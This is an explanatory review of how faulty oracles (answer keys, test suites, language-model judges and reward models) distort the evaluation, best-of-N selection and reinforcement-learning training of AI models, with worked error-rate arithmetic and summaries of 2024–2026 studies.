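# Unreliable Oracles in Automated Evaluation: How They Corrupt Selection and How to Validate Them

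## What an oracle is and how it can be wrong

In the automated evaluation of AI systems, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output counts as correct. It can be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a comparison with a stored solution, or a second language model that judges the output. Developers use oracles because their systems produce far more output than people can read. They may have a model attempt one problem a hundred times and keep a single attempt, train the next model on the attempts that passed, or rank ten competing systems by pass rate. All of these choices depend on the oracle's verdicts, so its mistakes affect them too.

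The term "oracle" comes from software testing, where William Howden introduced it in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the testing site DevelopSense, he described a test oracle as an external mechanism for checking a program's output. It could consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design. Running a program on thousands of inputs is easy to automate, but determining the correct outputs often is not, since people write many programs to find answers nobody has yet. Elaine Weyuker discussed such cases in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle. She also described checking a program's output against that of a second program written separately for the same job, which she called a pseudo-oracle.

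*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. It covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles specified in a formal description of the program and 245 with oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version or the documentation. Another 76 dealt with implicit oracles, which catch obvious faults like a crash, and 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle exists. The survey also defines the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Nobody has access to it outside trivial cases, but it is the standard for measuring a real oracle's error.

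### The kinds of oracle now in use

A candidate is an output submitted to the oracle. It can be an answer, a program, or the finished run of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. The reference is the stored answer or solution that the oracle compares the candidate to. The grader is the code that compares them.

A grader with an answer key checks whether the candidate's reply matches the stored answer exactly or contains it as a string. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a checklist of the ways each method can fail. Exact matching rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. A string search for "refundable" accepts "not refundable", and it also accepts a reply that lists every possible answer.

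For code, the usual oracle is a test suite, which runs the candidate program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. It can catch only the faults that those inputs expose. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu(x), a function that returns zero for every negative number. Testing it on random negative inputs cannot show whether a candidate has implemented it, because a program that always returns zero would also pass.

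When an agent's task is to change a database or a set of files, the grader can compare the end state with the one the reference solution produces. The agent can then take any route to that state. But the reference has to cover every acceptable end state, and the grader has to check the parts of the state that the task should have left unchanged. Otherwise, an agent that issues the right refund but also deletes another customer's order will pass. Some evaluations combine methods. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes how a run in tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, passes only if the database matches and the agent's messages contain certain strings.

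Where no such check is possible, evaluators use a judge, a language model that reads the candidate and gives a verdict. The judge may also be given a reference or a list of criteria. A learned scorer is a model trained to give each candidate a number, and it becomes an oracle once somebody sets a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more wrong candidates and usually more correct ones too. The closest earlier concept in the testing literature is the probabilistic oracle of Barr and colleagues, which returns a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false.

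### Where a fault can sit

A wrong verdict can start in the reference, in the grader or judge, or in the material that reaches them. The distinction matters in practice because a check on one will not find a fault in another. Three invented cases:

- **Reference.** A question asks how many working days lie strictly between two dates. The person who wrote the key counted both end dates and stored 23, though the answer is 21. The oracle rejects every model that counts correctly and accepts any model that repeats the miscount.
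- **Grader.** The key correctly holds "1,250". The parser stops reading at the comma, so it turns both the reference and the candidate into 1. A candidate that answers "1,900" passes.
- **Input.** A judge with sound criteria rules on long reports, but the script that calls it cuts each report off after 4,000 words. One report has a false conclusion on its last page. The judge never receives that page and accepts the report.

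A badly designed task is a separate problem from a faulty oracle. Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity, which holds when a positive verdict means that the agent did the task, from task validity, which holds when only an agent with the target ability can do the task. Outcome validity depends on the oracle. Tau-bench had several tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and such tasks lack task validity even if the grader compares end states flawlessly.

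### Why the faults stay silent

A fault in ordinary software tends to show up because some test fails, but an oracle, as Chen writes, "is exercised by every test run and tested by none." People treat a benchmark's grader as the definition of success, so they have no other judgment to compare it with. Checking the grader against the stored solution does not help much if the two share a mistake, because they will still agree.

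An oracle's error can also nearly always be mistaken for a failure by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents restore software that no longer runs or rebuild engineering programs from their specifications. The team logged 28 defects in its own hidden graders, and in all but one case it had first attributed the discrepancy to the model. Twenty-four of the defects rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. One of those two forced the team to withdraw a claim it had already made. The imbalance may partly reflect where auditors look, since a surprising failure prompts people to check the logs and a pass rarely does.

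A case from Chen's audit shows that an oracle can fail without anything crashing. To grade a run, tau-bench's reward function resets the database, replays the reference solution in it and records the result. It did not restore the agent's end state afterwards. The value it returned was correct, and the benchmark's own runner was unaffected because it reads that value only once. But Chen's evaluation code scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution's state. The grader was therefore comparing the reference with itself, and even an agent that had changed nothing got full marks for the database. Over 4,320 runs, the recorded success rate was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the logged actions against a clean database.

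### Error rates and what they do to the accepted pile

Four quantities describe an oracle at work. The base rate, *p*, is the share of candidates that are truly correct before any selection. The true-accept rate, *τ*, is the probability that the oracle accepts a correct candidate (statisticians call it sensitivity). The false-accept rate, *f*, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, which is one minus the specificity. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are truly correct, and it follows from the other three:

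precision = *pτ* / (*pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in the software testing paper *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, call an oracle complete if it accepts everything correct (the ideal *τ* = 1) and sound if it accepts nothing wrong (the ideal *f* = 0). Designers mostly aim for completeness but can still miss it. For example, an oracle that expects 1⅓ may reject 1.3334 even though that is accurate enough for the application. Staats and colleagues write that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because an oracle that observes only some of a program's outputs will miss faults in the rest.

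If an oracle with *τ* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05 judges 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are correct, it accepts 90 of the correct candidates and 45 (5%) of the 900 wrong ones. A third of the 135 candidates it accepts are therefore wrong. Yet it errs on only 55 candidates, the 10 it wrongly rejects and the 45 it wrongly accepts, so its accuracy is 94.5%. Somebody who hears that figure would probably not guess that so many of its acceptances are wrong.

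The wrong candidates outnumber the correct ones nine to one, so even a small *f* lets many of them through. With the same *τ* and *f*, precision would be about 95% at a base rate of one half and about 15% at a base rate of 1%, although the oracle's overall error at 1% would be slightly lower than in the running example, at about 5%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to an oracle's usefulness. At a base rate of 10%, an oracle that rejected everything would be 90% accurate but useless. When correct candidates are scarce, lowering *f* also improves precision more than raising *τ* does. In the running example, a perfect *τ* lifts precision only from 67% to 69%, while halving *f* lifts it to 80%. Only 10 of the 865 rejected candidates are correct.

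These calculations assume that errors are random, meaning that they occur independently across candidates and at the same rates for every system. Random errors shrink the measured gap between systems but, given enough candidates, don't reverse their order. If one system is correct on 10% of its candidates and another on 20%, the oracle in the example accepts 13.5% of the first system's candidates and 22% of the second's, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 8.5.

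Differential error is oracle error whose rate differs between the systems or candidates being compared, and a larger sample does not remove it. If two systems are both correct 10% of the time, but one formats its answers in a way that confuses the parser and raises *f* to 0.10, its acceptance rate is 18% against the other's 13.5%, and it appears a third better. Chen's corrected runs contain a real example. The fault only turned failures into passes, so each agent's false-accept rate is its false passes divided by its true failures, which is about 0.70 for one of the four agents and 0.94 for another. The agent with the highest recorded score, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 98.0%, dropped to third place, nearly nine points behind the new leader. Its recorded lead had been too small to be meaningful, but the corrected gap was large enough to distinguish the two agents. The comparison covers 30 tasks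 and one provider, so it is better evidence about the oracle than about the models.

Correlated error is the tendency of different oracles, or repeated runs of the same oracle, to be wrong on the same candidates. The stronger this tendency, the less a second verdict helps. If two oracles with the rates above err independently and a candidate must pass both, 81 correct candidates and only about two wrong ones get through, for a precision of 97%. If they err on exactly the same candidates, adding the second oracle changes nothing, and a third of the accepted candidates are still wrong. Real pairs fall somewhere between these cases, and agreement between two oracles does not by itself show where. False accepts similarly limit the gain from sampling a model more times.

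### What authority a verdict rests on

Two oracles can have the same form but deserve very different levels of trust. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 peer-reviewed studies in which a language model either writes the oracle for a piece of software or acts as the oracle. It sorts the studies by what one would cite to defend a verdict.

| Source of authority | What one would point to | Studies |
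|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description of intended behaviour | 35 |
| Implementation | The present code or its existing tests | 17 |
| Model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | 17 |
| Human criteria | A rubric or ruling supplied for the occasion | 7 |
| Separate implementation | Another program for the same job | 5 |
| Prior version | What an earlier release did | 2 |
| Implicit signals | A crash or malformed output | 0 |

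Their running example is a function that should say whether 1900 was a leap year. It was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. With a specification, one can look up the rule. An oracle that treats the current code's output as correct will catch a later change but miss a bug that is already there. A model that relies on its own knowledge may well get the rule right, but if it gets it wrong, its verdict looks just like a correct one.

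This is why Mughal and Bilal warn that an oracle with no external anchor can be wrong without any sign of it. People can read and dispute a defective specification, and a second implementation will sometimes disagree with the first, but a model used alone gives only a verdict, perhaps with an explanation it also wrote. Asking it again measures its consistency, and a model with a fixed misconception will repeat the same error. The problem is likely to be worst when the candidates come from the same model or a closely related one, since the judge may then accept mistakes it would have made itself.

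The phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is produced but not what it is based on. Of the 22 studies in the review that used a model this way, nine relied on the model's own knowledge and eight on a specification. Across all 83 studies, 42 needed no specification, which is convenient because many programs have none.

The review covers models that test ordinary software, not tests of the models themselves, so its proportions may not hold for AI benchmarks. Its ranking of sources by trustworthiness is a conceptual argument without measured error rates, and a bad specification can be worse than a good second implementation. More troubling, most of the studies (52) judged an oracle by comparing it with a known oracle, and only 13 planted faults in the software to see whether the oracle would catch them. Studies reported oracles too weak to catch faults in 38 cases and oracles so strict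 that they reject correct behaviour in 11. Liu and colleagues found the reverse in their own graders, and how often people report an error is a poor measure of how often it happens.

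## What oracle errors do when one candidate is picked from many

A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will almost certainly solve it at least once in a hundred. Developers use this by drawing many candidates for the same task, running the oracle on each and submitting one that passes. Coverage is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem and found that coverage kept growing throughout that range. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bug reports, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250.

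They counted an issue as resolved when at least one candidate passed its tests, so a wrong candidate that passed counted too. Anyone who uses the same tests to pick the candidate and to report the success rate will likewise overstate the gain from drawing more candidates.

### A ceiling that more draws cannot lift

Suppose a developer draws *N* candidates for one task and submits one at random from those the oracle accepts, or nothing if it rejects them all. The probability that a single draw is correct and passes is *a* = *τp*. The probability that it passes at all, rightly or wrongly, is *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*). At least one of the *N* draws passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, and a random accepted candidate is correct with probability *a*/*s*, which is the oracle's precision. Multiplying the two gives:

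success = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays the same, so the chance of success can never exceed *a*/*s*, however many candidates the developer draws. Iyengar (2026) proves the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and extends it to draws from several models. The proof uses the fact that choosing at random among accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling all the candidates and taking the first that passes. A system that selects this way can therefore stop at its first acceptance without reducing its chance of success.

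With the oracle from the running example (*τ* = 0.90, *f* = 0.05), the formula gives these figures for a task that the model solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 1% of the time:

| Draws | *p* = 0.10: a correct candidate exists | *p* = 0.10: a correct one is submitted | *p* = 0.01: a correct candidate exists | *p* = 0.01: a correct one is submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.9% |
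| 10 | 65% | 51% | 10% | 7% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 26% | 13% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% | 63% | 15% |

The developer's chance of submitting a correct candidate has a ceiling of 67% on the easier task, and 30 draws nearly reach it. On the harder task the ceiling is 15%. After 100 draws, at least one candidate is correct 63% of the time, but the developer submits a correct one only 15% of the time, and another thousand draws would add almost nothing. With a single draw, using the oracle slightly lowers that chance, because it sometimes rejects a correct candidate when it is the only one.

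The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are the odds before selection, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *τ*/*f*. Here *τ*/*f* is 18, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 2 to 1. To reach a ceiling of 90% on the harder task, *τ*/*f* would have to be 891, so an oracle with *τ* = 0.90 would need a false-accept rate of about one in a thousand. A poor oracle matters less at small budgets. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most *N* × *f*, compared with an oracle that has the same *τ* and never accepts a wrong candidate. Ten draws with *f* = 0.001 lose at most one percentage point.

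False rejections lower the ceiling in repeated sampling whenever *f* is positive, because each correct candidate the oracle rejects leaves wrong ones with a larger share of those it accepts. Halving *τ* to 0.45 in the running example lowers the ceiling from 67% to 50%. Drawing again makes up for false rejections only if *f* is zero. The ceiling is then 100% for any positive *τ*, and a low *τ* only means more draws. False rejections can also be common. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed.

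The formula assumes that all draws for a given task have the same *p*, *τ* and *f*, and that they are independent in both whether they are correct and whether they pass. Independence fails if later attempts build on earlier ones, and Iyengar warns that duplicated or near-duplicated answers may bias the result at large *N*. The rates can differ between tasks, but then one has to apply the formula to each task and average the results. Averaging the rates first can give a badly wrong answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would give 96% coverage. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

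### The ceiling in real models

The argument that false acceptances limit what repeated sampling can achieve comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They asked whether a weak model with unlimited attempts could match a strong model with one attempt. Their tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Each has an extended version, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. They used the original tests as the oracle and the extended tests as the ground truth. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

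The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests, and this relationship was nearly linear across model families. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted them to integers first. The original tests contained only integers, so they could not reveal the error. For many of the models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. These models cannot match GPT-4o by generating more candidates, even if generating them is free.

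Most of the effect came from tasks with weak tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks in the analysis, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. The extended tests also had faults. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a comparison function that raised errors on large numbers. If they had kept these tasks, they would have counted correct programs as false acceptances.

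The models range from CodeGen to GPT-4o, which was the strongest of them and is now several generations behind. The precision figures are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model with any oracle that has a positive *f*.

Iyengar reexamined this result in 2026 with 17 models on HumanEval+ and ten on MBPP+. This was more a reanalysis than a replication, because the programs and test verdicts came from the release of Stroebl and colleagues. For new evidence, Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs, also from 2024 models, against the public example tests and then the full set. In all three datasets, stronger models had higher false-accept rates. On HumanEval+, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

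This result is compatible with the 2024 finding because the two papers use "false positive" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is *f*. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time with *f* = 0.015, the strong one is right 85% of the time with *f* = 0.31, and the tests accept every correct program. Precision is then 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

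So *f* depends on both the oracle and the model, and a rate measured on last year's model may be much too low for this year's. With learned scorers, known as reward models, part of the problem is the threshold. Iyengar applied one fixed threshold to 19 reward models' scores for wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold separately for each model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that returns only pass or fail, because it has no threshold.

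### Why late acceptances are more often false

If *p*, *τ* and *f* are known and fixed, an acceptance on the fiftieth draw is as likely to be correct as one on the first. In practice nobody knows *p* for a new task, and each rejection makes a low *p* more likely. If half the tasks in a pool have *p* = 0.10 and half have *p* = 0.01, about 49% of first-draw acceptances by the oracle from the running example are false. After ten rejections, the task is more likely to be one with *p* = 0.01, and 59% of acceptances on the next draw are false. After 30 rejections, 77% are false.

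Stroebl and colleagues describe HumanEval with a model of this kind, using rates they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy for Llama (87% of attempts are correct) and 42% are hard (13% are correct). The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share rises because easy tasks tend to be accepted early, and by the third attempt nearly all the remaining tasks are hard.

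How much this matters depends on how harmful a false acceptance is. If submitting a correct program gains 1 and submitting a wrong one loses *c*, submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only when the odds that it is correct are better than *c* to 1. For a task of known difficulty, these odds are the same on every attempt, so the best number of attempts is either zero or as many as possible. When difficulty varies, the odds worsen with every rejection, and the best number is usually finite. In the Llama example, the odds are about 5 to 1 on the first attempt, 1.4 to 1 on the second and 0.7 to 1 on the third. The best number of attempts is therefore two if *c* = 1 and zero if *c* is above 5.

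Stroebl and colleagues also tested this on HumanEval with 200 programs per task. A correct submission scored 1, a false acceptance carried a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. They shuffled the order of the programs 1,000 times and averaged the score after each number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, so the model was useless for that purpose even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. At low penalties, many more attempts were worthwhile for the Code Llama and Command models because their false acceptances increased much more slowly. The researchers could not explain this difference. They also had no data on how much harm false acceptances do in real deployments, so the penalties are only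 illustrative.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) check late acceptances more directly in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They had Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, write up to eight solutions per problem for a large set of mathematics problems, and used an answer key as the oracle. They sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get a usable mix of accepted and rejected solutions, and drew 100 accepted solutions at random from each group. Three mathematicians with doctorates re-marked these solutions without knowing which group each came from. Two language models re-marked a further 1,000 solutions per group.

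| Attempts needed | False, by human marking | False, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False, by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The trend has the same direction in every column. With 100 solutions per group and one marker for each solution, the human figures are uncertain by nine or ten points either way, so the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the one between 28% and 49% probably isn't. Rao and colleagues also prove that the trend should appear under simple assumptions. If *f* is constant, the oracle accepts every correct solution, and every value of *p* is equally likely beforehand, the chance that a lone acceptance among *N* draws is false rises with *N*.

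The levels are harder to interpret than the trend. These solutions had all matched the key already, so markers who rejected one did so mostly because of its reasoning, or because they had found a defect in the key. The two language models were instructed to fail any solution whose argument did not support its answer. That stricter standard is right for someone who wants to train a model on the solutions or publish a proof, but someone who needs only the final number would count fewer of these acceptances as false.

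There is also some evidence that a model's reasoning can be valid on problems it rarely solves. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the right answer on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and judged over 90% of them valid. Among problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 chains were valid and one was not. The other three belonged to a problem whose stored answer was wrong. The sample includes only five of these hard problems, and the arithmetic is simple, so it doesn't contradict the result on harder mathematics. It suggests that the rise in false acceptances depends on how easily a bad argument can reach the right answer.

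Repeated rejection is also a reason to move on to another problem. In *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), Meir, Keidar and colleagues compare two ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among a large pool of problems. The first works on each problem until it passes, which can use up every attempt on a single very hard one. The second gives every unsolved problem one attempt per round and removes problems once they pass. They prove that the second way does better whenever problems differ in difficulty, because an untried problem is more likely to pass than one that has already failed. The proof also covers imperfect oracles, as long as *τ* is greater than *f*.

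### Picking the highest score

Many systems don't choose at random among accepted candidates. They score every candidate and submit the one with the highest score. The average precision above a threshold then no longer sets the limit. As the number of draws grows, the winning score moves towards the top of the range, so what counts is the precision up there. If correct candidates have score density *g*<sub>c</sub> and wrong ones *g*<sub>w</sub>, the probability that a candidate with score *y* is correct is:

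*η*(*y*) = *p* *g*<sub>c</sub>(*y*) / (*p* *g*<sub>c</sub>(*y*) + (1 − *p*) *g*<sub>w</sub>(*y*))

Iyengar proves that if *η* approaches a limit at the upper end of the scores, the success rate converges to that limit. When only a finite number of scores are possible, such as whole marks out of ten, the limit is the precision among candidates with the top mark.

Picking the highest-scoring candidate can be better or worse than choosing at random among the accepted ones. In the running example, with *p* = 0.10, suppose the oracle also gives scores and a fifth of the correct candidates reach the highest band. If only 0.5% of the wrong ones reach it, precision in that band is 82%, well above the 67% ceiling for random choice. If 3% of the wrong ones reach it, precision is 43%. The overall *τ* and *f* are the same in both cases, so a developer can't use them to choose between the two methods.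 The developer has to measure how often correct and wrong candidates score near the top of the scale, where a calibration set usually has the fewest examples.

In the bad case, drawing more candidates can lower the success rate. It rises to about 52% at 20 draws, then falls to 43% at 100, because by then some wrong candidate has nearly always reached the top band. Random choice among accepted candidates never declines like this on a single task. Top-score selection is better than random choice when the highest scores still separate right answers from wrong ones, but worse when some kind of wrong answer earns top marks, such as a fluent solution based on a common misconception.

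Iyengar found both outcomes with Weaver, a score that pools several weaker judges and reward models. The candidates came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the highest-scoring candidate was correct 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 draws, while the candidate chosen using accept-or-reject judges was correct about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring candidate was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when choosing with a single judge call per candidate.

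Top-score selection also beat acceptance thresholds on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of bug reports. A coding agent attempted each issue 22 times, and a language model estimated the probability that each patch was right. Submitting the top-scored patch beat the best of three thresholds by 1.8 points with one attempt and by 4.4 points with 16. Some of this advantage comes from the scoring rule, which counts rejecting every patch as a failure. A threshold can do that, whereas top-score selection always submits something. With one attempt, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The result could differ if a bad patch does more damage than no patch.

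Another common method is majority vote, which submits the most frequent final answer among the candidates. The formula does not cover this method, because whether a candidate wins depends on the other candidates' answers. Accuracy still has a limit, which is the share of problems on which the correct answer is also the model's most frequent one. More draws only make it clearer which answer is most frequent, so a correct solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts never wins.

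This explains the widest gap in the experiments. Iyengar reports that a majority vote over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems stalls near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. Brown and colleagues had collected those answers, up to 10,000 for each of 128 problems. They also tried a reward model and a vote weighted by its scores. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 draws to 98.44% at 10,000, while the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is from 2024, and a stronger model would put the correct answer first more often, but the cause of the plateau would be the same.

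### Choosing the number of draws from a labelled pilot

Drawing several candidates can still help despite the oracle's errors. On the easier task in the running example, ten draws raise the success rate from 9% to 51%. Iyengar proposes a method called SPLIT for finding the right number of draws. The developer first runs a pilot, drawing typically 8 to 64 candidates for each of a set of tasks and recording both the oracle's verdict and whether each candidate is truly correct. SPLIT uses these records to estimate how *p*, *τ* and *f* vary between tasks and how often different models fail on the same tasks. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each way of using a budget and picks the best. The options include which models to draw from, how many candidates to draw, how many judge calls to make and where to set the threshold.

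Iyengar tested SPLIT by running the pilot on a random half of the tasks and spending the budget on the other half. Regret is how many percentage points the result falls short of the best choice in hindsight. The table compares the best-suited version of SPLIT with a simple rule that a developer might use instead.

| Decision | SPLIT's regret | Simple rule | Its regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and draws, MATH, simulated oracle | 0.54 | Use the strongest model | 12.35 |
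| Models and draws, CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | Use the strongest model | 0.94 |
| Judge calls, MATH-500 | 0.06 | One call per candidate | 0.10 |
| Judge calls, GPQA | 0.02 | One call per candidate | 2.58 |
| Threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | Always 0.5 | 2.62 |

The simple rules fail under different conditions. Using one judge call per candidate is fine on MATH-500, where several judges tend to accept the same wrong answer, but loses 2.6 points on GPQA, where extra calls help. A fixed threshold is too strict for one attempt and too lenient for many. SPLIT used no threshold for one attempt, a low one for two and a higher one for four or more.

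SPLIT can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the options. On CodeContests with real tests, its largest error in predicting an option's success rate averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the budget, while its regret averaged between 0.2 and 1.2. Most of the error came from differences between the two halves of the tasks, which shifted all the options together.

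The figure of 12.35 probably makes SPLIT look better than it is. At the smallest budgets, one draw from the strongest model costs more than the whole budget, so the rule of always using that model submits nothing, which no sensible developer would do. With real tests on CodeContests, the difference between SPLIT and the strongest model could have been due to chance. If prices depend little on model size, always using the strongest model beats SPLIT by about half a point. A rule adapted from earlier work on dividing a budget between solving and checking also did slightly better than SPLIT on MATH-500 and in one of the CodeContests comparisons.

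SPLIT predicts success at much larger numbers of draws more accurately than a simple power-law curve fitted to the pilot in some settings, and less accurately in others. The curve keeps rising after actual success has reached the oracle's ceiling. With a simulated oracle and up to 8,192 draws, the curve's average error was 7.6 points and SPLIT's was 1.9. SPLIT's advantage shrank to about half a point with real tests on code. The curve was slightly better for coverage alone and clearly better for top-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, where its average error was 1.6 points and SPLIT's was 3.3. SPLIT did worse there because its estimate depends heavily on the few candidates with extreme scores.

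The pilot must also resemble the system that the developer will use. Iyengar tried to forecast the joint coverage of 175 coding systems from a small pilot of the oldest ones, and every method's forecast was far too low because the later systems were much stronger. Although the pilot is small compared with the deployment, it still needs 2,048 correctness labels per model for 32 candidates on each of 64 MATH problems. In these experiments, the labels came free from answer keys and full test suites. A team without these would have to pay people to label the candidates, and any errors in the labels would carry over into the plan.

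SPLIT also maximises the chance of submitting something correct and treats a wrong submission the same as no submission. It therefore never recommends skipping a task, although Stroebl and colleagues found that skipping is best when false acceptances are very harmful. The pilot provides the information needed to correct this. A developer who can set a penalty for a false acceptance can multiply it by how often each option submits something wrong, subtract the result from that option's predicted success, and include submitting nothing as an option.

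## What oracle errors do in training and self-improvement loops

In reinforcement learning, the oracle's verdicts change the model, so a repeated mistake can affect everything the model writes afterwards. When a developer is only picking one candidate from many, a wrong verdict spoils just that submission. During training, the model produces several candidates for a task, the oracle gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. GRPO scores each candidate by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of candidates with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores.

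### Why random errors may only slow learning

Suppose the oracle's errors depend only on whether a candidate is correct, and let *c* be 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

expected reward = *f* + (*τ* − *f*)*c*

This equation appears in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of oracle errors in reinforcement learning. The oracle from the running example gives a correct candidate an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.05, where a perfect oracle would give 1 and 0. With either oracle, the model that is correct most often gets the highest average reward, so the errors do not change what the model should learn. Subtracting the group average removes the constant *f*, and the errors only shrink the learning signal to *τ* − *f*, or 0.85 of its full size.

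Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this means for GRPO. If *τ* is greater than *f*, the share of wrong candidates falls towards zero. If the two are equal, the model drifts without improving, and if *τ* is smaller, it loses what it had learned. At *τ* − *f* = 0.5, they predict that training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect oracle. They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the test suite's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

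| *τ* | *f* | *τ* − *f* | Solved on first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning reverses where the theory predicts. But every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment does not show that noise leaves the final result unchanged. Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

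The two rows with *τ* − *f* = 0.3 also differ, possibly because the signal is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. An oracle that accepts no wrong candidates and few correct ones gives very few rewards early in training, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal. At the model's starting accuracy, the paper's formula makes this signal more than twice as strong as the signal from the oracle that accepts 70% of wrong candidates.

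### Where the argument breaks down

The argument is about averages, but training uses a limited number of candidates, which adds random fluctuations that shrink only with the square root of that number. Oracle errors weaken the signal without reducing these fluctuations, so matching the precision of clean rewards takes roughly 1/(*τ* − *f*)² times as many candidates. That is 1.4 times as many in the running example, but 100 times if *τ* − *f* is 0.1. On a fixed budget, this slower learning produces a worse model.

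Many developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Training settles where the reward signal and the penalty balance, which is closer to the start when the signal is weaker. Longer training does not remove this difference. The analysis in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the same result. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors lowered the scores of the models in that paper's experiments by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, though part of the loss may come from leaving out a standard limit on the size of updates.

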